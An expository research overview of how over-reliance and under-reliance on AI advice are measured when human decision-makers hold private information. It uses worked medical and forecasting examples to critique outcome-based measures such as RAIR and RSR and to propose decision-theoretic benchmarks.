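# Measuring human over-reliance and under-reliance on AI when people hold private information

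## Background: AI advice, private information and what reliance means

A person who makes a decision using an AI system's output can mistakenly follow it too much (over-reliance) or too little (under-reliance). When the person also knows something that the output leaves out, it is hard to tell which mistake they made and how much worse it made the decision.

A doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a lung infection. The drug has unpleasant side effects, and many patients recover without it. She examines him, notices that he looks well and has no cough, and leans against treatment. A program then displays a 70% probability of infection based on his chest X-ray, without using her observations. At this hospital, 70% is high enough to recommend the drug. Her initial leaning is her first answer, the program's output is the AI's advice, and what she does next is her final decision. If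 she sends him home without the drug, she overrides the advice.

Researchers studied this arrangement with human advisors long before they studied it with software. In what they call the judge-advisor framework, a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) traces how studies of AI-assisted decisions adopted the framework, with the AI as advisor. Those studies surged around 2020 and mostly used models that output a single label. The framework requires a clear separation between what the person thought and what the AI contributed. The doctor's case has that separation, but a long exchange with a chatbot often doesn't, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the usual measures work less well in such exchanges.

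### Reliance is something people do

Reliance is behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. A doctor can distrust the program and still follow it because eleven people are waiting outside. Reliance also differs from agreement. If she had already decided to treat the patient, the 70% would have changed nothing, but anyone measuring reliance by how often doctors and the program agree would still count her decision as influenced by it.

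Many studies look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the advice. When the answer is a quantity, researchers more often use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moved toward the advice divided by how far the advice was from their first answer. A shop manager who expects to sell 100 units, receives a forecast of 140 and orders 120 has given the advice a weight of (120 − 100) / (140 − 100), or one half.

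Neither figure shows whether the person relied too much. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets out the usual test, which counts accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance. Such outcome-based measures do not account for what the person knew at the time.

### What counts as private information

Private information is anything a person knows that helps predict the outcome and that the AI's advice does not take into account. The doctor's impression of her patient is one example. Another is the shop manager's knowledge that last week's sales jumped because a school placed a one-off order, if the forecasting software has only the sales figures. An interviewer may have heard a candidate explain the two-year gap that a CV-screening tool counted against him. A judge setting bail may learn in the courtroom that the defendant's sister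 has offered to drive him to the hearing. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) studies private information in a working deployment, examining whether and how college advisors use information from outside the algorithm that assists them.

Information is private here if the person has it and the AI does not, so it need not be secret or even unrecorded. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 227 professional radiologists that used an image classifier whose only input was the chest X-ray. The patient's vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes existed in hospital files, but privacy law makes such text slow and costly to prepare for training a model. For a radiologist working with that classifier, the whole clinical history is private information. That history can matter a good deal when,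 for example, an X-ray shows an opaque patch that may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, and cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* uses a slightly narrower definition, in which public information is data that the algorithm uses and private information is data that only the human can use. The broader wording, "does not take into account", is more practical for measurement because it depends on the advice actually given, not on what a system with access to more data could have used. If the hospital adds the clinical notes to next year's model, the notes stop being private information to the extent that the model's output reflects them.

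Knowledge that the AI's advice already reflects does not count as private information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who does not realise that an AI recommendation already incorporates key test results, and who adds those results to it a second time. The results give the physician no reason to depart from the advice. The evidence that the person and the AI share is called the information overlap, and people who misjudge it count the same evidence twice.

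People can also hold knowledge that predicts nothing. A judge may form a strong impression from a defendant's posture, but the impression is noise unless posture is related to turning up for trial. *Man and machine* (2026), on AI and judicial decisions, points out that the AI lacks some of the information available to judges, while judges are inconsistent in how they process all of their information, including the part only they have. A judge may therefore override the AI because of private information or because of noise, and may feel equally sure in both cases.

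### Private information and skill

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes information asymmetry, where the human and the AI have different information, from capability asymmetry, where they differ in how skilfully they process information. To study information asymmetry, the researchers trained a model to predict house prices from tabular data and gave participants its prediction along with a photograph of the house, which the model had never received. To study capability asymmetry, they had participants classify images with help from models whose abilities differed from their own. Both kinds of asymmetry allowed people and AI together to outperform either alone.

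A developer may be able to match a radiologist's skill by training a better model on the same X-rays, but no amount of training on X-rays alone will give it the patient's history.

In ordinary records, unfortunately, skill and private information look much alike. An analyst may find that doctors' first answers help to predict outcomes even after allowing for the AI's advice, and this could be because the doctors knew more or because they read the same scan better. An experimenter can pull the two apart by controlling who gets which facts. Agarwal and colleagues did so: each radiologist read some cases with the clinical history and some without, and some with the AI's predictions and some without. The history improved their diagnoses on average. Since the same people, with the same skill, worked under both conditions, the gain has to come from the information. (Diagnoses here count as better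 when they come closer to the combined opinion of five specialist chest radiologists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.)

### Signals and probabilities

A signal is an observation that carries information about the outcome, such as a test result, a patient's pallor or the AI's number. The prior probability is the chance of the outcome before any signal arrives. For a disease, this is roughly how common it is among similar patients. The posterior probability is the chance that the signals warrant once they have arrived, and a doctor's actual belief may differ from it.

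Amin and colleagues describe a case that shows how signals combine, in which a disease is very rare and treatment makes sense only above some threshold probability. In an illustrative version, one patient in a hundred has the disease, so the prior odds are 1 to 99, and treatment is worthwhile above 50%. The doctor notices a sign that is twenty times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. This raises the odds to 20 to 99, a posterior probability of about 17%, so she would not treat. The AI's output, based on different evidence, is also twenty times as likely for a patient with the disease as for one without it, and on its own would also give 17%. Together, the two signals raise the odds to 400 to 99, or about 80%, so she should treat. Multiplying the factors is valid only if the two signals are independent among patients with the disease and also among patients without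 it. If both came from the same blood test, most of the second factor of twenty would be double counting.

Calibration is a property of stated probabilities. An AI's estimates are calibrated if, of all the patients to whom it assigns 70%, about 70% turn out to have the disease, and likewise at every other value. It is a good property for advice to have, but it is a statement about groups. Return to the doctor with the lung patient and suppose that, of 100 patients at 70%, half look ill and half look well, and that 90% of the first half and 50% of the second are infected:

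0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%.

The AI's estimate of 70% is right on average, but the doctor can see that this patient looks well, and the best available estimate for him or her is 50%. A doctor who changed 70% to 50% would be correcting the estimate for this patient, which wouldn't show that the AI is faulty.

### Payoffs and complementary performance

Whether the correction should change the doctor's decision depends on how bad each error would be. A scoring rule, or payoff function, assigns a payoff to each decision once the outcome is known. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The payoff is −50 for carrying one on a dry day, −100 for getting caught in the rain without one, and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff of a decision is the average of its payoffs,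 weighted by the probability of each outcome. The doctor acts on her beliefs, but the weights have to be the correct probabilities because those determine how her patients fare on average under each decision.

Suppose that treating an uninfected patient lowers the payoff by 6 units and leaving an infected one untreated lowers it by 4. If the doctor treats all 100 patients with a 70% chance of infection, she treats 30 who are not infected and loses 180 units. If she treats only those who look ill, she treats 5 uninfected patients (30 units) and leaves 25 infected ones untreated (100 units), losing 130 in total. Her private information therefore raises the expected payoff from −1.8 to −1.3 per patient. With the losses from the umbrella example, a missed infection would instead be twice as bad as an unneeded treatment. She should then treat even the patients who look well, because they have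 a 50% chance of infection, so accurately observing who looks well has no value for this decision.

Some scoring rules apply to stated probabilities instead of actions. A common one sets the penalty as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with infection counted as 1 and no infection as 0. Stating 70% for every patient gives an average penalty of 0.21. Stating 90% or 50%, depending on how the patient looks, lowers it to 0.17. Under this rule, observing the patient has value regardless of the drug's side effects.

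Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) formally require the pair's total error on a set of cases to be lower than that of either the person or the AI alone. They also stress that this comparison needs the true outcomes, so nobody can use it while deciding, and that it is purely relative, so a poor doctor and a poor program can meet the condition and still perform poorly together.

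Private information is one of the main reasons to expect complementary performance, but results so far have been disappointing. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that people working with AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone. In the radiology experiment, the classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not improve their average performance. Such results don't show whether people had nothing to add, had something to add but dropped it in favour of the AI, or ignored the AI when it was more accurate.

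### The wrong finding leads to the wrong remedy

These explanations call for different responses. Ibrahim and colleagues list remedies for over-reliance, such as disclaimers or an extra click that slows users down at critical points. A finding of under-reliance suggests persuading people to trust the system more or taking them out of the decision. Either kind of remedy makes decisions worse when applied to the wrong problem. A hospital that mistakes the doctor's overrides for stubbornness and orders her to follow the program moves its patients from −1.3 back to −1.8. Automating the decision has the same effect, and the hospital also stops collecting the observation that led to the better result.

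Sometimes the same person both over-relies and under-relies on an algorithm. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked participants to predict demand for 20 products after showing them an algorithm's predictions. People tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they knew anything useful about the product. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, and this raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. A warning screen would push all their answers away from the algorithm, including those already too far from it. In a second experiment, showing users which factors the algorithm used helped them judge when to depart from it and cut prediction error by 25%.

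## Why counting correct and incorrect AI advice misjudges people

Hospitals usually decide whether their doctors follow an AI program too much or too little by counting the incorrect advice they accepted and the correct advice they rejected, as judged by outcomes. This count is quick to make and easy to explain, but a doctor who made the best possible use of everything she knew can still appear to rely on the program too much or too little.

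### The standard measures

The simplest version consists of two rates:

over-reliance = (cases where the person accepts incorrect advice) / (all cases where the advice is incorrect)

under-reliance = (cases where the person rejects correct advice) / (all cases where the advice is correct)

Researchers can compute both rates from ordinary records because neither requires a first answer. When they have first answers, many also report the switch fraction, which is another name for the reliance level and doesn't depend on who was right.

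A doctor who accepts correct advice may simply have reached the same conclusion already. For that reason Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer before they see the advice, and count only the cases in which either the person or the AI was right to begin with, but not both. They compute two ratios:

relative AI reliance (RAIR) = (cases where the person gives up a wrong first answer for correct advice) / (all cases where the first answer is wrong and the advice correct)

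relative self-reliance (RSR) = (cases where the person keeps a correct first answer against incorrect advice) / (all cases where the first answer is correct and the advice incorrect)

RAIR and RSR each range from 0 to 1. When there are only two possible answers, 1 − RAIR is the rate of under-reliance in these cases and 1 − RSR is the rate of over-reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the ratios on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with a model's advice. About half of them also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the model. Without highlights, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%. With highlights, RAIR rose to 39%, while RSR was 69%, which was not a statistically significant change. The group without highlights gave up 30% of its wrong answers when the advice was correct and 28% of its correct answers when the advice was wrong, so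 it switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. The researchers took the 72% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but a high RSR can simply mean that people seldom change their minds, so it has to be read together with RAIR.

These measures are still the usual ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* examines 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Thirteen measure over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten RAIR, nine RSR and eight the switch fraction. The reviewers selected studies that used measures of this kind, so the counts show which of them are popular but not how many researchers use something else.

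Newer experiments still judge reliance by whether the AI's advice was correct. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced quiz players competed in teams with AI teammates. On the bonus questions, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI systems and then gave a final answer. The paper reports under-reliance of 3.9% and over-reliance of 1.7%, both judged by who turned out to be right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses RAIR and RSR as main results. Its 46 participants, most without medical expertise, decided from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two models in turn.

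### One hundred patients

Suppose an AI predicts disease for 100 patients, each with a probability of 70%. The AI is calibrated, so 70 of them have the disease. The doctor can check for a sign that the AI has no data on. Of the 60 patients with the sign, 90% have the disease, and of the 40 without it, 40% do.

| | Diseased | Not diseased | Best decision | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present (60 patients) | 54 | 6 | Follow the AI | 54 |
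| Sign absent (40 patients) | 16 | 24 | Override the AI | 24 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | | 78 |

If a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, the doctor should choose the more likely diagnosis for each patient. If one error is worse, the best policy can change. She follows the AI for the 60 patients with the sign and overrides it for the other 40. She makes 78 correct decisions, compared with 70 for the AI alone. Nobody who has only the AI's advice and the sign can expect to do better, because that information separates the patients into just two groups and she has made the better choice for each.

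By the standard count, her over-reliance is 20%, because the AI was wrong about 30 patients and she accepted its advice for 6 of them. Her under-reliance is 23%, because it was right about 70 and she rejected its advice for 16. No warning screen or training course could improve her decisions unless it gave her new information about the patients, yet anyone reading these figures would think she relied on the AI too much in some cases and too little in others.

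The percentages also depend heavily on the denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists another version of over-reliance, which is the number of correct first answers that people changed to incorrect ones, divided by the number of times they initially disagreed with the AI. If the doctor's first answers followed the sign, she disagreed with the AI 40 times and never switched, so her over-reliance by this measure is zero instead of 20%.

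RAIR and RSR also misjudge her. Suppose again that her first answers follow the sign, and compare her with two colleagues. All three follow the AI when the sign is present. When it is absent, one colleague tosses a coin and the other still follows the AI. The figures for the colleague who tosses a coin are averages.

| When the sign is absent | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | RAIR | RSR | Correct decisions |
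|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override the AI | 20% | 23% | 0 | 1 | 78 |
| Toss a coin | 60% | 11% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 74 |
| Follow the AI | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 70 |

The two ratios add up to 1 in every row because these doctors can't tell patients without the sign apart. Each doctor therefore switches for the same share of the 16 who are diseased as of the 24 who aren't. Overriding is better only because 24 is more than 16, and neither ratio reflects that difference, since each is a share within one group.

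The labels researchers give the ratios can rank people in the wrong order. Von Felten and colleagues sort participants by whether each ratio exceeds one third, the chance level when there are three diseases to choose from. By this rule, the best of the three doctors is "self-reliant", which they describe as under-relying on AI advice, while the doctor who tosses a coin is "collaborative".

### Hindsight

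The 16 diseased patients without the sign look exactly like the 24 healthy ones when the doctor has to decide. She would have to be right about all 100 patients to avoid ever being counted as over-reliant or under-reliant. Schemmer and colleagues accept that perfect scores are mostly unattainable, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect. They call reliance appropriate when it leads to complementary performance. The doctor also fails that test on these patients, because her first answers were already right 78 times.

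Something similar may have happened to the quiz teams. When one of the two AI systems agreed with a team's wrong first answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%, which Gor and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. But these teams had two matching answers against one. Whether they were wrong to keep their answer depends on how often matching answers were correct, and the under-reliance rate can't show that because it counts only cases in which they were incorrect. If two matching answers are right more often than the third, a sensible team would keep its answer and would sometimes be wrong.

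Scoring reliance in hindsight can also penalize people for believing what the researchers told them. von Felten and colleagues trained one of their two models on data with far too many dengue cases, and it diagnosed dengue too often. They had told participants that dengue was very rare and that Europe had recorded only six locally acquired cases. Average RAIR was 0.12 with this model and 0.55 with the other model, which was trained on balanced data. The researchers suggest that some people noticed the errors and stopped relying on the AI even when it was right. That is plausible, but anyone who believed the description of dengue also had good reason to reject most dengue diagnoses. Each time the patient did have dengue, that reasonable rejection lowered the participant's RAIR.

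Hindsight can also make people's decisions look better than they were. The doctor who always follows the AI is right about 16 patients without the sign. The usual count treats these as 16 instances of appropriate reliance, even though she chose the less likely answer each time and was lucky.

### The size of a mistake

A yes-or-no count gives every mistake the same weight. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that mistakenly following an AI is a bigger concern when the person's own judgement was much more likely to be right than when the two were about equally likely to be right.

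Suppose a doctor accepts an AI's diagnosis of disease for ten patients who each have a 49% chance of disease, given everything she knows. On average, she is wrong about 5.1 of them, and all of those errors count as over-reliance. She would have been wrong about 4.9 if she had overridden the AI, so following it adds 0.2 errors. If each patient instead had a 10% chance of disease, she would be wrong about 9 by following the AI and 1 by overriding it, a difference of 8. The over-reliance count is less than twice as high in the second case, but following the AI adds 40 times as many errors.

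Comparing a person's reliance level with the best possible level has the same weakness. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case in which neither the AI nor the person has any information about the outcome. Every reliance level from 0% to 100% then performs equally badly, so being far from the "best" level doesn't make the person's decisions any worse.

Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in real data when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the AI, because explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Participants did follow the AI more often than was best, but Guo and colleagues estimate that this lowered their performance only slightly,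 and that choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it lowered their performance far more.

### Cases where the person and the AI agree

Six of the doctor's errors involved healthy patients who had the sign. The simple rate counts all six as over-reliance, although she was already leaning towards "disease" and would have made the same errors without the program.

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this by leaving out every case in which the first answer and the advice match. They argue that if the final decision also matches, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment, and that if it differs, it is doubtful that "reliance" is the right word. The reasoning is sound, but leaving these cases out removes 60 of the doctor's 100 patients from the measurement.

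Some of the omitted cases can be important. In the earlier example of a patient with signs of a rare disease, the doctor's evidence and the AI's justify treatment only when combined, so the doctor's first answer and the AI's advice are both not to treat. If she leaves the patient untreated, she has failed to combine the two pieces of evidence, and combining them is much of the reason for giving her the AI. RAIR and RSR both leave out this mistake, and they would also leave out her success if she combined the evidence and treated him.

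This can happen in practice. The quiz teams reached the correct answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AI systems had it at first. The ratios don't count these successes because they require one side to be right at the start. Two of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* use a scheme that also labels cases of agreement as beneficial or detrimental, but these labels still depend on the outcome.

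### The contradiction

The usual count can lead researchers to the opposite of the right remedy. Guo and colleagues describe a common result in which a person does better with an AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. She would have done better by always following the AI, which suggests under-reliance. But researchers apply the standard definitions, find that most of her errors came from accepting incorrect advice, and report over-reliance.

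Invented numbers show how this comes about. An AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person working alone gets 65. When they work together she overrides the AI ten times, with no idea when it is wrong. On average, eight of those overrides replace a correct answer and two replace an incorrect one, leaving her with 74 correct decisions. Of her 26 errors, 18 are incorrect advice that she accepted and 8 are correct advice that she rejected:

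over-reliance = 18 / 20 = 90%

under-reliance = 8 / 80 = 10%

A manager with these figures would tell her to question the AI more often. If she overrides it twenty times instead of ten, still at random, she makes 68 correct decisions instead of 74. If she never overrides it, she makes 80, and her over-reliance reaches 100%.

Counting how often people follow incorrect AI advice treats every such case as over-reliance, even when the person could not have known the advice was wrong. The resulting rate is little help in judging whether a person should follow the AI less, unless there is also some evidence that she can tell good advice from bad.

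### How reliance and accuracy limit each other

The person in the last example could also have improved without changing how often she followed the AI. If all ten of her overrides had been on the AI's mistakes, she would have been right 90 times. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, calculate the range of accuracy possible at each rate of following. They consider yes-or-no decisions in which the person sees the advice from the start and gives no answer before it. The rate of following, which they call adherence, is therefore the share of all advice the person follows, including advice she would have agreed with anyway.

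Write p for the AI's accuracy and A for adherence, both in per cent. Their result, in a shortened form, is

highest possible accuracy = 100 − |p − A|

lowest possible accuracy = |p + A − 100|

Someone who follows 90% of the advice of an AI that is right 80% of the time must be right in 70% to 90% of cases. If they can't tell correct advice from incorrect, they will on average be right in A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p) of cases, where A and p are these two rates written as fractions. Here that is 74%, the same accuracy as the woman who overrode the AI at random.

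The more accurate an AI is, the less often a person can override it and still match its accuracy. If the AI is right p% of the time, a person who follows it less than (2p − 100)% of the time is certain to be less accurate than the AI, however well she chooses when to override it. This minimum is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time.

The formulas also show why accuracy alone is a poor guide to behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine adding two kinds of explanation to an AI that is 70% accurate. At first, people follow half of its advice at random and are right half of the time. One explanation lowers adherence to 30%, and people follow only correct advice. The other raises adherence to 90%, and people override only correct advice. People's accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. Judged by accuracy alone, the explanations would seem equally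 good, although the first taught people when to follow the AI and the second only made them follow it more.

The account has a problem when it is used to judge people. Perfect accuracy is possible only when adherence equals the AI's accuracy, so Schoeffer and colleagues suggest calling lower adherence under-reliance and higher adherence over-reliance. By that standard, the doctor with 100 patients under-relies, since she follows 60% of advice that is 70% accurate. A colleague who can't see the sign and has nothing else to go on should follow all of the advice, because each extra piece she follows raises her expected accuracy. Yet by the same standard, she over-relies. If she instead followed a random 70% of the advice, as the standard implies she should, her accuracy would fall from 70% to 58%.

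At 60% adherence, the upper limit is 90 patients judged correctly. The doctor could reach it only by recognising all 30 of the AI's mistakes, and the sign doesn't give her enough information to do that. The limits are calculated without considering what anyone knows, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap between 78 and 90 she could have closed.

### What the counts are good for

Researchers have sensible reasons to keep using these measures. To work out what the doctor should have done, they would have to know that the sign exists, record it for each patient and estimate how common the disease is with and without it. They can calculate the standard rates from just the advice, the decision and the outcome, plus a first answer for RAIR and RSR, without modelling what anyone believed or should have believed. This helps when every case is different, as with hotel reviews, and nobody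 can observe the same evidence twice.

They also work reasonably well for comparing conditions within one experiment. If researchers randomly assign people to see highlights or not, and draw the reviews from the same pool, judging by hindsight is equally unfair to both groups. Schemmer and colleagues could therefore conclude that highlights probably raised RAIR (the difference was on the edge of statistical significance) without deciding what the right level of RAIR was. The comparison is weaker when the cases differ between conditions. von Felten and colleagues sampled 30 correct and 30 incorrect diagnoses from each of their models, which kept the visible accuracy equal, but the mix of diseases differed, so some of the difference in RAIR may come from the patients rather than from how people treated the AI.

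Using equal amounts of correct and incorrect advice has another limitation. The model in the hotel-review experiment was 86% accurate, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right about only half of them, and they gave participants no figure for its accuracy. This design supplies enough errors to measure RSR, but the resulting levels of RAIR and RSR are weak evidence of how people would do with the model in ordinary use, where its advice would usually be correct.

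The counts are most trustworthy when the person could have checked the answer. Suppose a lawyer has a contract open on her desk, and an AI summary gives its term as three years. If the term is actually two years, she could have avoided the mistake of accepting the summary by reading the contract. As long as checking was worth her time, the outcome is a fair test of her decision, because the evidence she had was enough to settle the question.

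Counting is also useful when the harm matters more than the blame. Schemmer and colleagues point out that it makes an ethical difference whether an AI led a person to abandon a correct decision or the person would have failed anyway. A hospital investigating an injury may want to know how often the program leads doctors to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. It can find out by counting those switches, even if every doctor who switched had good reason to.

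### Grading the outcome or the strategy

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld distinguish outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. As Guo and colleagues describe the distinction, the first depends on whether the advice a person accepted or rejected proved correct, and the second on whether the AI or the person could be expected to do better. RAIR, RSR and the standard rates are all outcome-graded.

The doctor with 100 patients made 22 mistakes in relying on the AI if she is graded by outcome, but none if she is graded by strategy, because she followed the AI whenever it was more likely to be right and overrode it otherwise. Her colleague, who always follows the AI, made 30 mistakes by outcome and 40 by strategy. Following the AI counts as a strategy mistake for all 40 patients without the sign, including the 16 for whom the AI happened to be right.

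Grading by outcome and grading by strategy give the same result when the evidence settles the answer, as it does for the lawyer with the contract. In other cases, only grading by strategy requires deciding whose knowledge of the patients to use, because that knowledge determines how well the AI and the doctor can be expected to do. A supervisor who has the AI's record but has never heard of the sign would expect the AI to be right for 70% of these patients, so he would mark all 40 of the doctor's overrides as mistakes.

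## Step one: decide what information the benchmark may use

The supervisor is wrong to mark all 40 overrides as mistakes because he compares the doctor with someone who has only the AI's advice, when she also has the sign. An evaluator can avoid this error by deciding, before collecting any data, what information the ideal decision-maker in the comparison may use. The rational benchmark is the best expected payoff that this decision-maker could reach, so it depends on that information.

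### Over-reliance and under-reliance in a single case

Write r for the AI's advice, s for the person's private signal, y for the outcome and S(a, y) for the payoff of action a when the outcome is y. The expected payoff of an action is

V(a | r, s) = Σ P(y | r, s) × S(a, y), summed over the possible outcomes y.

Let a_AI be the action the AI recommends. If the AI gives only a probability, a_AI is the best action for someone who has nothing else to go on. Then:

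over-reliance = the person chooses a_AI, although V(a | r, s) > V(a_AI | r, s) for some other action a

under-reliance = the person chooses another action a, although V(a_AI | r, s) > V(a | r, s)

The cost of the mistake is the difference between the highest V available and the V of the action chosen.

Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1 and an incorrect one 0. In the earlier example of 100 patients, those without the sign have a 40% chance of disease, so following the AI has an expected score of 0.4 and overriding it 0.6. A doctor who follows the AI for one of these patients over-relies on it and lowers the expected score by 0.2, even if the patient turns out to have the disease. For a patient with the sign, overriding the AI is under-reliance and lowers the expected score by 0.8.

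When people choose among more than two actions, some mistakes are neither over-reliance nor under-reliance. For example, a doctor choosing among three diagnoses may reject the AI's for a more likely one but still miss the most likely one.

Guo and colleagues instead apply the two terms to a whole set of cases. By their definition, a person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than a rational decision-maker's, and under-relies if it is lower. Suppose a doctor follows the AI for ten patients when she should override it, and overrides it for ten others when she should follow it. The case-level definition identifies all twenty decisions as wrong, but her overall reliance level matches the rational decision-maker's, so by Guo and colleagues' definition she neither over-relies nor under-relies. They measure the loss from her mistakes separately, as discrimination loss.

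### What the person believed

The probability in the formula is how often the outcome actually occurs among cases with the same advice and the same private signal. The person's own estimate may differ from this frequency.

Suppose two doctors each see a patient without the sign and diagnose disease, as the AI advises. The first wrongly believes the chance of disease is 60%, and her diagnosis follows from that belief. The second correctly believes it is 40% but follows the AI anyway. Both over-rely on the AI and lose 0.2. Teaching them what the missing sign means would help only the first doctor, because the second already knows.

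Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, divide such losses further, into four kinds. A person may end up with a wrong belief because she starts with the wrong idea of how common the disease is (prior loss), misreads the signal (receiver loss), or reads it correctly but changes her mind by the wrong amount (updating loss). She may also choose badly given the belief she ends up with (optimization loss), which includes slips caused by tiredness. Someone who misunderstands the task can show any of the four, so a test for any one of them is also a test of whether people understood the instructions.

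Two errors can cancel out. A doctor who wrongly puts the probability at 60% and then overrides the AI out of irritation has made the best decision for a patient without the sign, so the formula counts no mistake. To detect these errors, an evaluator has to ask for her probability as well as her decision.

### Five possible benchmarks

Take a different doctor, who sees 100 patients with a possible lung infection. The AI gives each of them a 70% chance of infection, 70 are infected, and both kinds of error are equally bad. Before seeing the advice, she says that 60 are infected and is right about 54 of them. She says that the other 40 are not infected and is right about 24. She knows more than these yes-or-no answers convey:

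- She gives 15 of the 40 a 45% chance of infection, and 10 of them are infected. She gives the remaining 25 a 10% chance, and 6 of them are infected.
- All 25 had a normal temperature. Five had told her that they had taken paracetamol, which lowers a fever, but she didn't make the connection. Four of these five are infected, compared with 2 of the other 20.

She also doesn't know what another clinic's tests showed for 8 of the 60 patients she thought were infected, because the results are in scanned attachments she had no time to open. Only 2 of those 8 are infected.

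After seeing the advice, she treats everyone except the 25 patients she gave a 10% chance. She is right 83 times. Whether any of her decisions count as mistakes depends on the benchmark.

| Information in the benchmark | Patients for whom overriding the AI is best | Best possible score | Her mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's advice alone | None | 70 | 25 of under-reliance |
| Advice and yes-or-no first answer | The 40 she thought were not infected | 78 | 15 of over-reliance |
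| Advice and stated probability | The 25 at 10% | 83 | None |
| Advice and full private signal | The 20 at 10% without paracetamol | 86 | 5 of under-reliance |
| Everything visible in the case | Those 20 and the 8 with a test result | 90 | 5 of under-reliance, 8 of over-reliance |

The best possible score never falls from one row to the next. Guo and colleagues define the benchmark for any set of signals V as the expected payoff of someone who takes the best action for each value of V:

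R(V) = E[ max over a of E[ S(a, y) | V ] ]

An extra signal cannot lower R(V), because the person who receives it can always ignore it. It raises R(V) only if it changes the best decision for some patients. If the doctor had divided her 60 patients into those at 95% and those at 85%, the benchmark would not have changed, because she should treat them all either way.

The argument requires each set of information to contain the one before it. A yes-or-no prediction can add information to a stated probability because people don't always say yes above 50%. Guo and colleagues reanalyse an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which participants' yes-or-no predictions of re-arrest did not match their stated probabilities in any uniform way. An evaluator who collects both should include them in the benchmark's information.

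Real people, unlike the ideal decision-maker, can do worse with more information. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers an algorithm that selects which facts about a case to show to a person who may have private information. If the person updates correctly, a designer who doesn't know what private information they have can safely plan for someone who has none. This guarantee doesn't hold if the person updates naively.

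For most questions about reliance, the benchmark should use the AI's advice and the person's full private signal. The doctor is then responsible for considering the paracetamol, which she knew about, but not the attachment, which she had never seen. When nobody can record the full signal, the next best option is to use her stated probability, although this assumes she interpreted her own evidence correctly.

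A yes-or-no first answer is a poor substitute for the person's probability. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when the AI system receives only a single label instead of the person's probabilities. Many independent answers to the same case would reveal those probabilities, but in practice there is only one. In the doctor example, the label "not infected" covers both a 45% and a 10% probability of infection, and a benchmark built on that label counts the doctor's 15 good decisions to follow the AI as over-reliance.

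### When a person beats the benchmark

If a benchmark leaves out private information, a person can score above its supposed maximum. In the original example of 100 patients, the best possible score with the AI's advice alone is 70, but the doctor who uses the sign scores 78. Nobody can do better on average than the best possible use of their information allows, so she must have information that the benchmark lacks. An evaluator who sees such a score should look for the missing signal before judging anyone's reliance.

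Luck is another possible explanation, but an unlikely one. If the AI's 70% reflected everything anyone could know about these patients, about 12 of her 40 overrides would be correct. She got 24 right, and the chance of getting at least that many by luck is less than 1 in 10,000.

An evaluator can also build the benchmark badly. Guo and colleagues give their ideal decision-maker the features of the case, the first answer and the AI's advice, and describe the resulting payoff as an upper bound on what any participant can expect. Explanations of the advice don't raise this bound because they are a garbling of the features and the advice, which means they are derived from these and add no new information about the outcome. The bound makes sense for an experiment in which participants see only what is on the screen. A doctor on a ward also sees the patient, and her first answer reflects only part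 of what she saw, so the bound may not hold for her.

This benchmark's ideal decision-maker must also adopt either the first answer or the advice. In the rare-disease example, both were against treatment. So a doctor who combines the evidence and treats can beat the benchmark even when it isn't missing any information.

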